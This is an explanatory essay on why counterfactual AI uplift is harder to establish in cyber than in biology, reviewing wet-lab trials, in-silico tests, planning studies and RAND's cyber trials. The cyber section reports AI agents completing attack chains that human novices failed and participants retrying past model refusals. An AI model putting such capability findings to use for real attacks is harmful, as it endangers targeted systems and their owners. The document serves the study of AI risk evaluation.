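# Why counterfactual AI uplift is harder to establish in cyber than in biology

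## What counterfactual uplift is and why a decision to halt AI training might depend on it

Counterfactual uplift is the difference between what people can do with an AI system and what the same people could do without it. AI companies, governments and outside researchers apply the idea mostly to the risks that an AI model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer systems. If a model produces alarming text on either subject, but a search engine would have turned up the same text, the model has given no uplift to a reader who wants to do harm.

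A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, either with a model or without, so researchers compare groups. In a human uplift study, they assign people, usually at random, to a group that has the AI system or a control group that does not, and give both the same task. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies, and found that some gave the control group only internet search while others added specialist software or human advisers. The baseline is whatever tools, information and help people have without the AI system, and the uplift depends on which baseline is used. Paskov and colleagues also note that some uplift studies find no improvement, despite the name.

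### Some terms from biology and computer security

Making a biological agent requires a wet lab, a laboratory where people physically handle biological or chemical materials. Much of the skill there is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to pass on in writing. Someone can read a correct protocol and still ruin the sample. For this reason, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study with complete beginners, separates "real" uplift, which shows up in laboratory work, from uplift in knowledge alone.

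In computer security, an exploit is code or a procedure that uses a software flaw to gain unauthorised control or access. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no fix is ready if an attacker finds it first. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools and takes many steps by itself towards a goal. Some agents already search for zero-days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of Big Sleep, a Google agent for security researchers, which in 2025 reportedly helped to foil an attempt to exploit a flaw.

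### The difference and the ratio

The simplest measure of uplift is a subtraction: the success rate of people with AI minus the success rate of people without it. The other common measure is a division. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose it as the main metric for harmful tasks:

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people alone)

A value of 1 means that the AI system made no difference, and a value of 5 means that people did five times as well with it. Suppose that 100 people attempt a security exercise alone and 10 succeed, while 25 succeed in an equally large group with AI. The difference is 15 percentage points and U is 2.5. Other success rates pull the two measures apart:

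| Success alone | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 15 points | 2.5 |
| 60% | 75% | 15 points | 1.25 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 5 |
| 0% | 15% | 15 points | infinite |

If people already succeed 60% of the time without AI, AI can multiply their success rate by at most 1.67, which would bring it to 100%. A rise from one success in a thousand attempts to five is a fivefold increase, but nearly everyone still fails. Whether that rise matters depends on how many people try and how much damage a single success does.

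When nobody succeeds unaided, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues call this result a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the AI system has enabled people to do a task they could not do before, and they reserve the highest scrutiny for it. But a small control group can have no successes by chance. If the true success rate of unaided people were 3%, about one in twenty control groups of 100 people would have no successes, and the real ratio in the last row of the table would be 5. An infinite ratio is therefore convincing only if the control group is large or there is some independent reason to think unaided people could not do the task.

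Studies may also measure performance by something other than success. In many studies, experts grade written plans. If a group's average grade rises from 20 to 40 out of 100, the ratio is 2 even if none of the plans would work.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to test the AI system by itself. They divide the performance of people with AI by the performance of people alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher. Suppose that in the security exercise above the AI alone had succeeded in 30 attempts out of 100. The result would be 25/30, or about 0.83, which means that the AI did worse with people involved and an attacker would do better to let it work alone. Comparing only people with AI and people without it would not show this.

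### Three questions behind one word

The most direct question about uplift is how much AI helps one person with one task, and human uplift studies are designed to measure this. The answer depends on the person. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting help but still lack expertise and the ability to carry out the physical work, whereas organised groups can pool skills and act on the same information. States may gain relatively less because they start from a high level, yet even a modest gain for a state could matter more. The answer also depends on how narrowly researchers define the task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, separately measures how much a model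 helps people draft an attack plan from nothing and how much it helps them improve an existing one.

A developer about to release a model instead asks what one more model adds when others are already available. The comparison is then with a person who can use last year's model or a competitor's. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, refer to competitors' models in this way in their safety policies. But small increases can accumulate. If each of ten successive models raises an attacker's success rate by a tenth over its predecessor, each shows a ratio of only 1.1, but the success rate with the tenth is about 2.6 times the rate without AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that a series of models could each look safe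 while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Risk accumulates faster when several developers are working at the same time. *marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of ten companies that each add 1% to the risk in a month and so add 10% together.

Governments and potential victims care most about how many more attacks succeed, and how bad those attacks are. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one type of attack as a product:

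expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

Counterfactual uplift is the difference between the number of successful attacks with AI and the number without it. Suppose that attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and succeed in 10% of them, which gives 100 successful attacks. If AI raises the success rate to 25%, the number becomes 250. If AI leaves the success rate alone but lets the same attackers make 3,000 attempts, it becomes 300. In the second case, a human uplift study that measured success per attempt would find a ratio of 1, even though successful attacks had tripled. Such a study can also overstate uplift, because AI may greatly help beginners who would never attack anyone.

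Anterola and colleagues put numbers into the formula for cyber, but they describe many of those numbers as their own illustrative assumptions. For biology, they judged the evidence too thin to support a numerical threshold.

### Where marginal-risk reasoning came from

Safety researchers use the term "marginal risk" for risk relative to some reference point, and other industries assessed risk this way before AI companies did. Williams and colleagues mention a principle of European transport regulation, "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

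In AI, the idea became prominent in the debate over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Once a developer has released such a model, it cannot take the copies back or normally see what people do with them. By early 2024 the United States and the European Union were working out how to treat these models, and researchers had published a series of warnings about misuse. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, describes the response to these warnings. It began with a policy brief that recommended comparing open models with closed ones or with older technology, and many of the same people later wrote a fuller paper.

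*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing how much risk open models add. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, presents evidence of what the models add, judges how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, though they did not call them wrong. They argued that a study can show a model giving accurate information about dangerous pathogens without showing whether the model adds anything to what is already on the internet.

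Kapoor and colleagues also worked through a cyber example, the automated search for software flaws. Attackers had long had tools for this, and they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in using open models this way, so they rated the marginal risk as low. The rating applied to the models of February 2024, and they expected the risk to change as models and defences developed. Their method has held up better than that rating, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recommends comparing open models with existing tools and with closed models. It criticises most evaluations for not doing so systematically.

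### Halt triggers and the demand for proof

A halt trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that requires AI training to stop or pause if it is met. The closest existing examples are in AI companies' safety policies, which tie protective measures to the appearance of dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. Anterola and colleagues report that, of the twelve policies METR compared, nine contained conditions for halting deployment (the release of a model to users) and eight contained conditions for halting development. The comparison is from 2025, and at least one of those policies, Anthropic's, has since changed.

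Stopping training leaves expensive hardware and staff idle, lets competitors catch up, and deprives the public of whatever good the model would have done. The designer of a trigger therefore has to say what harm a halt would prevent to justify these losses. That depends on uplift, because if attackers could do the same damage with other tools or models, the halt prevents nothing, however capable the model is. Companies already reason this way about less drastic measures. Williams and colleagues describe the intuition that a company has little reason to put time and resources into safeguards that leave the world no safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise holds that safety frameworks are most valuable where a model is more than an equally good substitute for existing tools.

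Strictly, the argument depends on evidence of additional harm in the world, and a human uplift study provides only part of that evidence. Not all existing thresholds require even evidence of uplift. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to uplift, while OpenAI's describe what a model can do.

It is harder to decide what to do when nobody has shown uplift or ruled it out. When uplift is difficult to measure, a rule that requires proof of it before a halt favours continued training, while a rule that requires developers to prove its absence favours stopping. Paskov and colleagues warn that weak studies can create false confidence or trigger needless burdens. Vaccaro and colleagues consider missing a danger worse than raising a false alarm. They want studies large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold improvement,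 and they suggest that regulators require a review when the ratio passes a preset value. A review is much milder than a halt, so people who would accept a review on uncertain evidence may not accept a halt.

### The claim about cyber

The claim that uplift is harder to establish in cyber than in biology has four parts. First, a biological attack requires wet-lab work that depends on tacit knowledge, and researchers can test whether AI helps people who lack that knowledge do the work, whereas a cyberattack has no laboratory step. Second, attackers already have good tools, many of them free, so the baseline is high even without AI. Third, cyberattacks are so common that AI's contribution is hard to detect against the background rate, the number of attacks that would occur without the AI system in question. The FBI alone received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, a figure that Anterola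 and colleagues cite as a lower bound. Fourth, results go out of date quickly, because models and defences change faster than researchers can plan, run and publish a trial. Someone who accepts all four parts could argue that cyber capability should not trigger a halt in training, because nobody could produce the proof of uplift needed to justify one.

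## How uplift is measured in biology and what laboratory work adds to the test

In biology, turning knowledge into harm takes physical work. Someone who learns from an AI model how to make a biological agent still has to keep living material in good condition, carry out many steps in the right order and notice when one goes wrong. Legitimate research in biology also needs physical work to test ideas. In describing an experiment in which its model GPT-5 improved a laboratory procedure, OpenAI contrasts biology with fields such as mathematics, where experts can check an idea rigorously without a physical experiment.

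The gap gives researchers a step to test in a human uplift study. They give novices a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of a dangerous one and count how many complete it with and without AI. The task ends with a sample that an instrument can measure, so the result does not depend on how convincing a plan looks to a grader.

Written tests cannot show whether a model enables a novice to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Writing for METR (2026), a researcher who helped run the largest laboratory trial so far recalls that it was still unclear whether such a model would give novices that ability. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, raised a similar doubt about the tests that AI companies rely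 on.

The hard part of designing an uplift test is choosing the task. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the task should be safe even when people make mistakes, and it should resemble something the attacker in question would need to do. Researchers should divide it into segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next, and score it by measurement rather than an observer's opinion. It should also be hard enough that few or no participants without AI can finish it, since a high success rate in the control group leaves little room to detect uplift.

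### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind, testing help from large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions each. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Hong and colleagues preregistered the trial, recording before it began which result would count as the main one, so that they could not pick a more striking one afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the work and advised on the design but, according to Hong and colleagues, had no authority over it.

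The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and 76 to work without it. The group without AI could use search engines, scientific papers, videos and forums, but could not post questions. The team blocked this group's access to AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The AI group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Both groups first took the same four-hour course in using AI.

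The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence but used harmless materials. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants were given only the goal of each task and had to work out the method and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

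| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 |
| All three core tasks, statistical model | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical single task, statistical model | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

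The first row is the preregistered main result, in which the AI group did slightly worse. But only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, so the difference means very little. Two more completions in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to about 1.18.

Cell culture comes closest to a clear effect. If AI had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least this large in favour of AI about 6% of the time, just missing the usual 5% standard. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figure falls to 2.5%. But that comparison leaves people out after randomisation, and Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so it is only suggestive. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

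Counting only finished tasks also hides partial progress. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI on 21 of them. People with AI were more likely to start a task and tended to get further, even when they did not finish.

### What the interval can and cannot exclude

With so few completions, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks and allowed for differences in difficulty and in individual skill. They decided on this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a preregistered one. It produced the estimate that people quote most often: with AI, a novice is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying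 within that range. (The interval for the main result also ends at 2.62, but that is a coincidence, as it comes from a separate calculation.)

If 20% of novices complete a task without AI, an estimate of 1.42 implies that about 28% would complete it with AI, while the ends of the interval imply 15% and 52%. The trial is therefore compatible with AI lowering novices' chances of success, leaving them unchanged or more than doubling them. Under the statistical model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%, which is a good reason to lean towards some uplift but well short of proof.

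Very large effects are unlikely. Vaccaro and colleagues gave a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect a study should be able to detect, and a ratio of 5 lies far outside the interval. Some fears about AI and biology imply effects of that size. This finding applies to novices working alone for eight weeks with mid-2025 models, in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, though it is often misread as showing that AI was no help. Hong and colleagues calculated the trial's chance of detecting an effect, given how rarely the internet group succeeded. They expressed the effect in odds, the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The trial would have had a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

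This evidence also does not support multiplying the single-task estimate of 1.42 to project large uplift for a whole weapon, which would require an attacker to complete many tasks. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the success rate for the whole sequence by about 2.9. For the three core tasks together, however, the same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, and the top of its interval is below 2.9.

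### Two smaller laboratory pilots

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab attempted a common three-day procedure, five with OpenAI's o1 model and the internet and five with the internet alone. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without it had finished.

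The ratio fell from 3 to 1.33 because people had another try. It also depends on how success is defined. A final chemical test confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without, which gives a ratio of 1.5. With groups this small, all three figures could easily be due to chance. If AI had no effect and four of the ten people were going to succeed at the first attempt anyway, chance would put at least three of them in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Experts also briefly helped people who were stuck, so the control group did not work entirely unaided. The results are consistent with uplift, as the Los Alamos team say, but also with no uplift.

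Anthropic ran an even smaller pilot in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic procedures. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no sign of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well. The company cautiously concluded that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many had suggested. Hong and colleagues expected beginners to struggle with cell culture because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of those without AI succeeded. If novices can pick up some laboratory skills from videos, the physical barrier is lower than experts assumed, whether or not AI lowers it further.

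### Trials on a screen and on paper

AI made a much bigger difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biological questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, worked either with AI throughout or without it throughout.

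Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The interval they give, from 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. The effect is large by either measure. On the virology troubleshooting test that o3 had done well on, novices averaged 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI averaged 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

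AI gave no advantage on one set of tasks, which involved designing a virus. Participants without AI scored 58% and those with it 53%, which Zhang and colleagues treat as no difference. They think this is because they gave every participant the scientific paper on which the task was based. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. If they are right about the paper, much of the uplift on such tasks comes from finding the relevant source, and people who already have it gain little from AI. The choice of baseline therefore affects measured uplift in biology too, even in tests without laboratory work.

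In planning trials, people write out how they would carry out an attack, and experts grade the plans. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had only eight to ten people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their work. Participants with Claude Opus 4 reportedly received grades 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, though this ratio doesn't measure how many plans would have worked. Anthropic adds that their plans also had substantially fewer critical failures. It calls such trials "imperfect proxies", but it could no longer rule out uplift from Claude Opus 4 and gave the model stricter safeguards as a precaution.

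Other planning trials have found less uplift. RAND, an American research organisation, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without the AI models of summer 2023 and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes that trial and reports a far larger study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, in which 527 participants, 139 of them in biology, planned attacks with or without an unreleased model. Experts judged the model's instructions as good as an expert's in 19% of the biological cases, yet the study found no material uplift in biology.

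To count as "material", an improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. This strict definition could have missed some help. The planning trials used different models, graders and definitions of success, so nobody can say which of these differences explains why Anthropic found uplift and the others did not.

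### Why results on paper and at the bench diverge

Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift than Hong and colleagues did. Newer models cannot explain the difference, because both studies used models from about the middle of 2025, with o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 available in both. The results differ partly because someone answering a question on a screen can hand in what the model wrote. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from the AI group often contained text written by a model, and that the models working alone frequently scored higher than the novices using them, so a test of this kind partly measures the model. In a laboratory, the participant has to turn the model's answer into a physical result, and any misunderstanding or clumsy work counts against them.

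Novices also often lack the knowledge to notice a model's mistakes. In the DNA task, Hong and colleagues found that models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. An expert might have spotted the errors or asked the model better questions.

Some knowledge may be hard to convey in text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, so better training in using the models might have increased the uplift. However, people who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

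Scoring also accounts for some of the gap. A laboratory trial that counts only completed tasks gives no credit for partial progress, and when Hong and colleagues counted progress through the smaller steps, AI looked more useful. The figures 4.16 and 1.42 therefore reflect different kinds of score as well as different kinds of work.

Tests without a physical step can show that people with AI have access to expert knowledge, but not that they could use it in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues provide strong evidence of that access and call laboratory use an urgent open question. This limitation is a reason to discount digital results only where someone must finish the job by hand. If the product of an attack is software or a series of commands, a digital test can cover most of the work, and no manual stage follows in which the advantage could disappear.

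### Why biology is not easy to measure either

Laboratory work tests uplift more clearly than a written plan does, but the trials so far have had trouble getting a clear answer, partly because researchers cannot easily tell in advance how hard a task will be. Anthropic's pilot was too easy to show much, and the Los Alamos team concluded that theirs was as well. Hong and colleagues set tasks that were too hard. They planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but far fewer did. Outside forecasters also overestimated the completion rates. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it, about double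 the true rate for the internet group and five times the true rate for the AI group.

A study of a difficult task needs many more participants. With the standard of proof that Hong and colleagues used in their planning, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as they had. If researchers choose a task that hardly anyone can do without AI, as the Los Alamos team advise, they will detect a huge effect but miss a moderate one, because so few people succeed. The Los Alamos team therefore give up on statistical significance and recommend observing in detail how people use AI and where they fail. A developer can use these observations to decide which kind of help to restrict, but they are less useful to someone who needs a number before deciding whether to stop an expensive project.

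The tasks are also stand-ins, because no responsible researcher would ask novices to make a real weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and kept the tasks separate, so participants never carried out the whole process. They warn that success in the trial would not show that someone could set up a laboratory or complete such a project alone. Researchers also can't check the results against real attacks, because biological attacks are rare and no one has a collection of AI-assisted attempts that would show whether a ratio of 1.42 in a trial corresponds to 1.42, 1 or 10 among people who mean harm.

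Laboratory trials are also slow. The Los Alamos team estimate that designing a trial, obtaining ethical approval, running it and interpreting the results takes weeks to months, which they consider too slow to repeat for every new AI system. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. GPT-5 came out during their trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached participants four days before it ended. By early October 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models released that year, so the best laboratory evidence was more than a year old.

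Perhaps the most serious objection is that the participants are unlike the members of a determined organisation. Novices are convenient to study because they are plentiful and roughly interchangeable, so random assignment produces similar groups. Hong and colleagues' participants worked alone for four hours a day, could not ask anyone for help and were not allowed to study the subject at home. An organised group could pool its members' skills and keep trying for years. Persistence alone changes the measured uplift, as the second attempts at Los Alamos showed, because it gives people without AI more chances to succeed.

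Experienced people might also gain more from AI in absolute terms, since they can recognise a wrong answer and already have the manual skills. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can let experts test and refine far more designs than before. There is little direct evidence of how much experts gain, because they are scarce and differ so much in training that small groups of them are hard to compare. No published laboratory trial seems to have measured this. Anthropic had one specialist question versions of Claude Opus 4 over two days. The specialist found some uplift in at least one place but thought the model unlikely to help experts to a substantially concerning degree. This was an informed opinion, with no control group for comparison.

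The laboratory step may become less of a barrier. GovAI points out that wet-lab work may become possible to automate, and in some early projects AI already designs the experiments while people carry them out. If an attacker could give the physical work to a machine or a hired laboratory, a trial of what novices can do by hand would miss much of the danger.

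## What uplift trials find in cyber, where a model can carry out the task itself

A cyberattack consists of actions on computers, so an AI model that can run software can take those actions itself. A novice using a chatbot still has to type the commands and read the results, much as a novice in a laboratory has to handle the samples, but an AI agent can do the typing and reading too. Researchers have tested both chatbot-assisted novices and agents on capture-the-flag challenges, which are contained security exercises where the participant breaks into a prepared system and retrieves a token. Retrieving the token proves that the break-in worked, so researchers don't have to judge whether a plan looks convincing.

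### A randomised trial with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps people who are not expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the resulting randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI. The models were o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. Participants attempted three attack chains, which are sequences of steps that make up a whole attack. The tasks involved operating across a network, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

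The estimated effects of AI on completion were generally not statistically significant at any skill level, and almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence that novices gain more.

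A gap of that size is weak evidence in a trial this small, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and the completion rate was 48% with AI and 30% without. The 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −3 to 39 percentage points. If the technical participants formed two groups of the same size, the interval for the difference between the novices' 18-point gain and the technical participants' 5-point gain would run from about −17 to 43 points. The group sizes and the 30% are invented, but researchers who divide 157 people by both skill and AI access should expect roughly this much uncertainty.

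A non-significant result does not show that AI was useless either. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to claim safety run an equivalence test, in which they decide in advance how large an effect would still be harmless and claim safety only if the data exclude anything larger. With a limit of 10 points, the result in the invented example would fail this test because the interval reaches 39.

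Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, without making them much better at every later step. A gain limited to the start adds little to the chance of completing a long attack. If people pass each of five steps 60% of the time, about 8% complete all five. Raising the pass rate to 90% on the first step alone increases that to about 12%, whereas raising it to 90% on all five steps increases it to 59%. The pattern was similar in the biology trial, where novices with AI were more likely to start a task and to get further in it, but no more likely to finish the core tasks.

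Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though again the differences were not statistically significant. This comparison leaves out everyone who failed. If AI enabled some slower people to finish, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, and the real gain could be larger.

Refusals also held participants back. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up attempts. In the largest biology trial, the developers had switched off their safety classifiers. RAND's trial therefore comes closer to measuring what an ordinary user of a public chatbot would gain, and may understate what someone could do with an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

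*CyberSecEval 3* (2024), an earlier paper by Meta, also found no significant uplift. Sixty-two Meta employees, half of them experienced in offensive security, attempted one exercise with only the internet and then a different one with both the internet and Llama 3 405B, a large open-weight model. Neither the experts nor the novices made significantly more progress with the model. Everyone worked without AI first, so practice or a difference in difficulty between the exercises could have created or hidden an effect. Vaccaro and colleagues count Meta's uplift testing among the studies too small for their purpose.

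### The same challenges, attempted by agents

A second RAND study, published in June 2026, made the first look out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and the fees totalled less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung. The human participants had spent up to eight hours on the harder challenges and had almost always failed.

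This result warrants caution. One model built on progress that another model had already made on the same system, so at least one run was quicker and cheaper than it would have been from scratch. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a finding, because a victim who only partly repairs a system may make the next attack easier. Solving each challenge shows that the agents can do it, but not how reliably. The people operating the agents were also researchers. The claim that a novice could do the same is a reasonable inference from how simple the prompts were, but it assumes that the novice can install Claude Code and recognise a hung process, and the study did not test it on novices.

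The two RAND studies also differ in both the age of their models and how the models were used. The later models were at least six months newer and worked as agents, while the earlier ones answered questions in a chat. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) helps separate these two changes. The researchers set 17 new challenges in a 24-hour student competition with 95 competitors, 41 of whom joined the study and received a chat assistant that ran three Claude models. They then gave the same challenges to four agent systems, each running the same three models.

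| Agent system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial security agent | 12 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| Claude Code | 11 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| NYU agent | 7 of 17 | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| Cybench agent | 3 of 17 | 2 of 17 | 1 of 17 |

The best combination of model and agent system would have come second among the human teams, after running for about four hours at a cost of less than $100. The model and the agent system mattered about equally. Sonnet 4.5 solved between 3 and 12 challenges depending on the agent system, and the best agent system had the same range depending on the model. Sonnet 4.5 would have looked nearly useless for this work if a researcher had tested it only in the weakest system.

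Many competitors had the same models in a chat window, so newer models cannot fully explain why agents do better. The comparison is uneven, though, because the agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, the competitors were mostly undergraduates, and nobody assigned people at random to work with or without AI.

The chat logs give some idea of what went wrong for the people. Participants had said beforehand that they wanted to understand a command before running it, but the median time between the assistant's suggestion and the participant's reply with the result was 23 seconds, and participants rejected fewer than 1% of the suggested commands. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought users were acting as little more than an interface between the AI and the computer. People with more experience of AI succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27%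 for those with less. The less experienced also accounted for 91% of the cases in which a model's safety rules blocked a request, such as one for a target's social security number.

People in cyber did have to turn the model's advice into action, but for many of these people that step was largely copying text from one window to another. An agent removes the step completely, and nothing comparable has yet happened in cell culture.

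Skilled people could still improve on what the agent achieved alone. The developers of the commercial agent went back to the five challenges it had failed and steered it by hand. In one, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a program that needed a screen on a machine without one, and someone then told it to read the program's code instead. With such help it solved two more challenges, which raised its score by 16%, from 4,900 to 5,700, enough for first place. Some of that gain may have come from the second attempt rather than the help, because the developers retried only the challenges the agent had failed.

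### What a study of assisted people then measures

RAND's results show why also testing the AI alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, is so important in cyber. Suppose 5% of people complete an attack chain alone, 10% complete it with a chatbot, and an agent completes it in 95% of its runs. A study comparing people with and without the chatbot would find a ratio of completion rates of 2. If the same people received the agent and let it run, the ratio would be 19, although none of them would have become better at hacking.

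The study's result could be anywhere from 2 to 19, depending on how participants use the AI. They might not know that an agent could do the whole job, or they might interrupt it and send it in the wrong direction. Once the AI alone outperforms the person it assists, a study of assisted people mostly measures how well they use it. This is useful to know because real attackers also use tools badly, but skill in using AI can spread quickly. One set of instructions posted online could move many people from 10% towards 95%.

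Uplift by definition concerns people, but the definition does not require them to do the work themselves. If a novice can start an agent that completes the task alone, the agent's success counts as the novice's. The AI-alone result is then better evidence of uplift than the score of someone struggling with a chatbot.

Trials still need a group of people without AI, because an agent that solves 95% of a set of challenges adds little for people who already solve 90% of them. RAND's first study showed that people below expert level almost never completed the harder chains, and its second showed that agents could. Together, these results come close to what Vaccaro and colleagues call a novel capability, at least for novices. Expert attackers could presumably complete such chains already.

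Agents also need to be scored differently from people, because anyone can rerun an agent from a fresh start. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give at least one success 97% of the time. Researchers who compare agents with people should therefore report the number of attempts and the cost as well as the success rate. Nine failed attempts cost a few dollars in an exercise, but on a real network any one of them might alert the owner.

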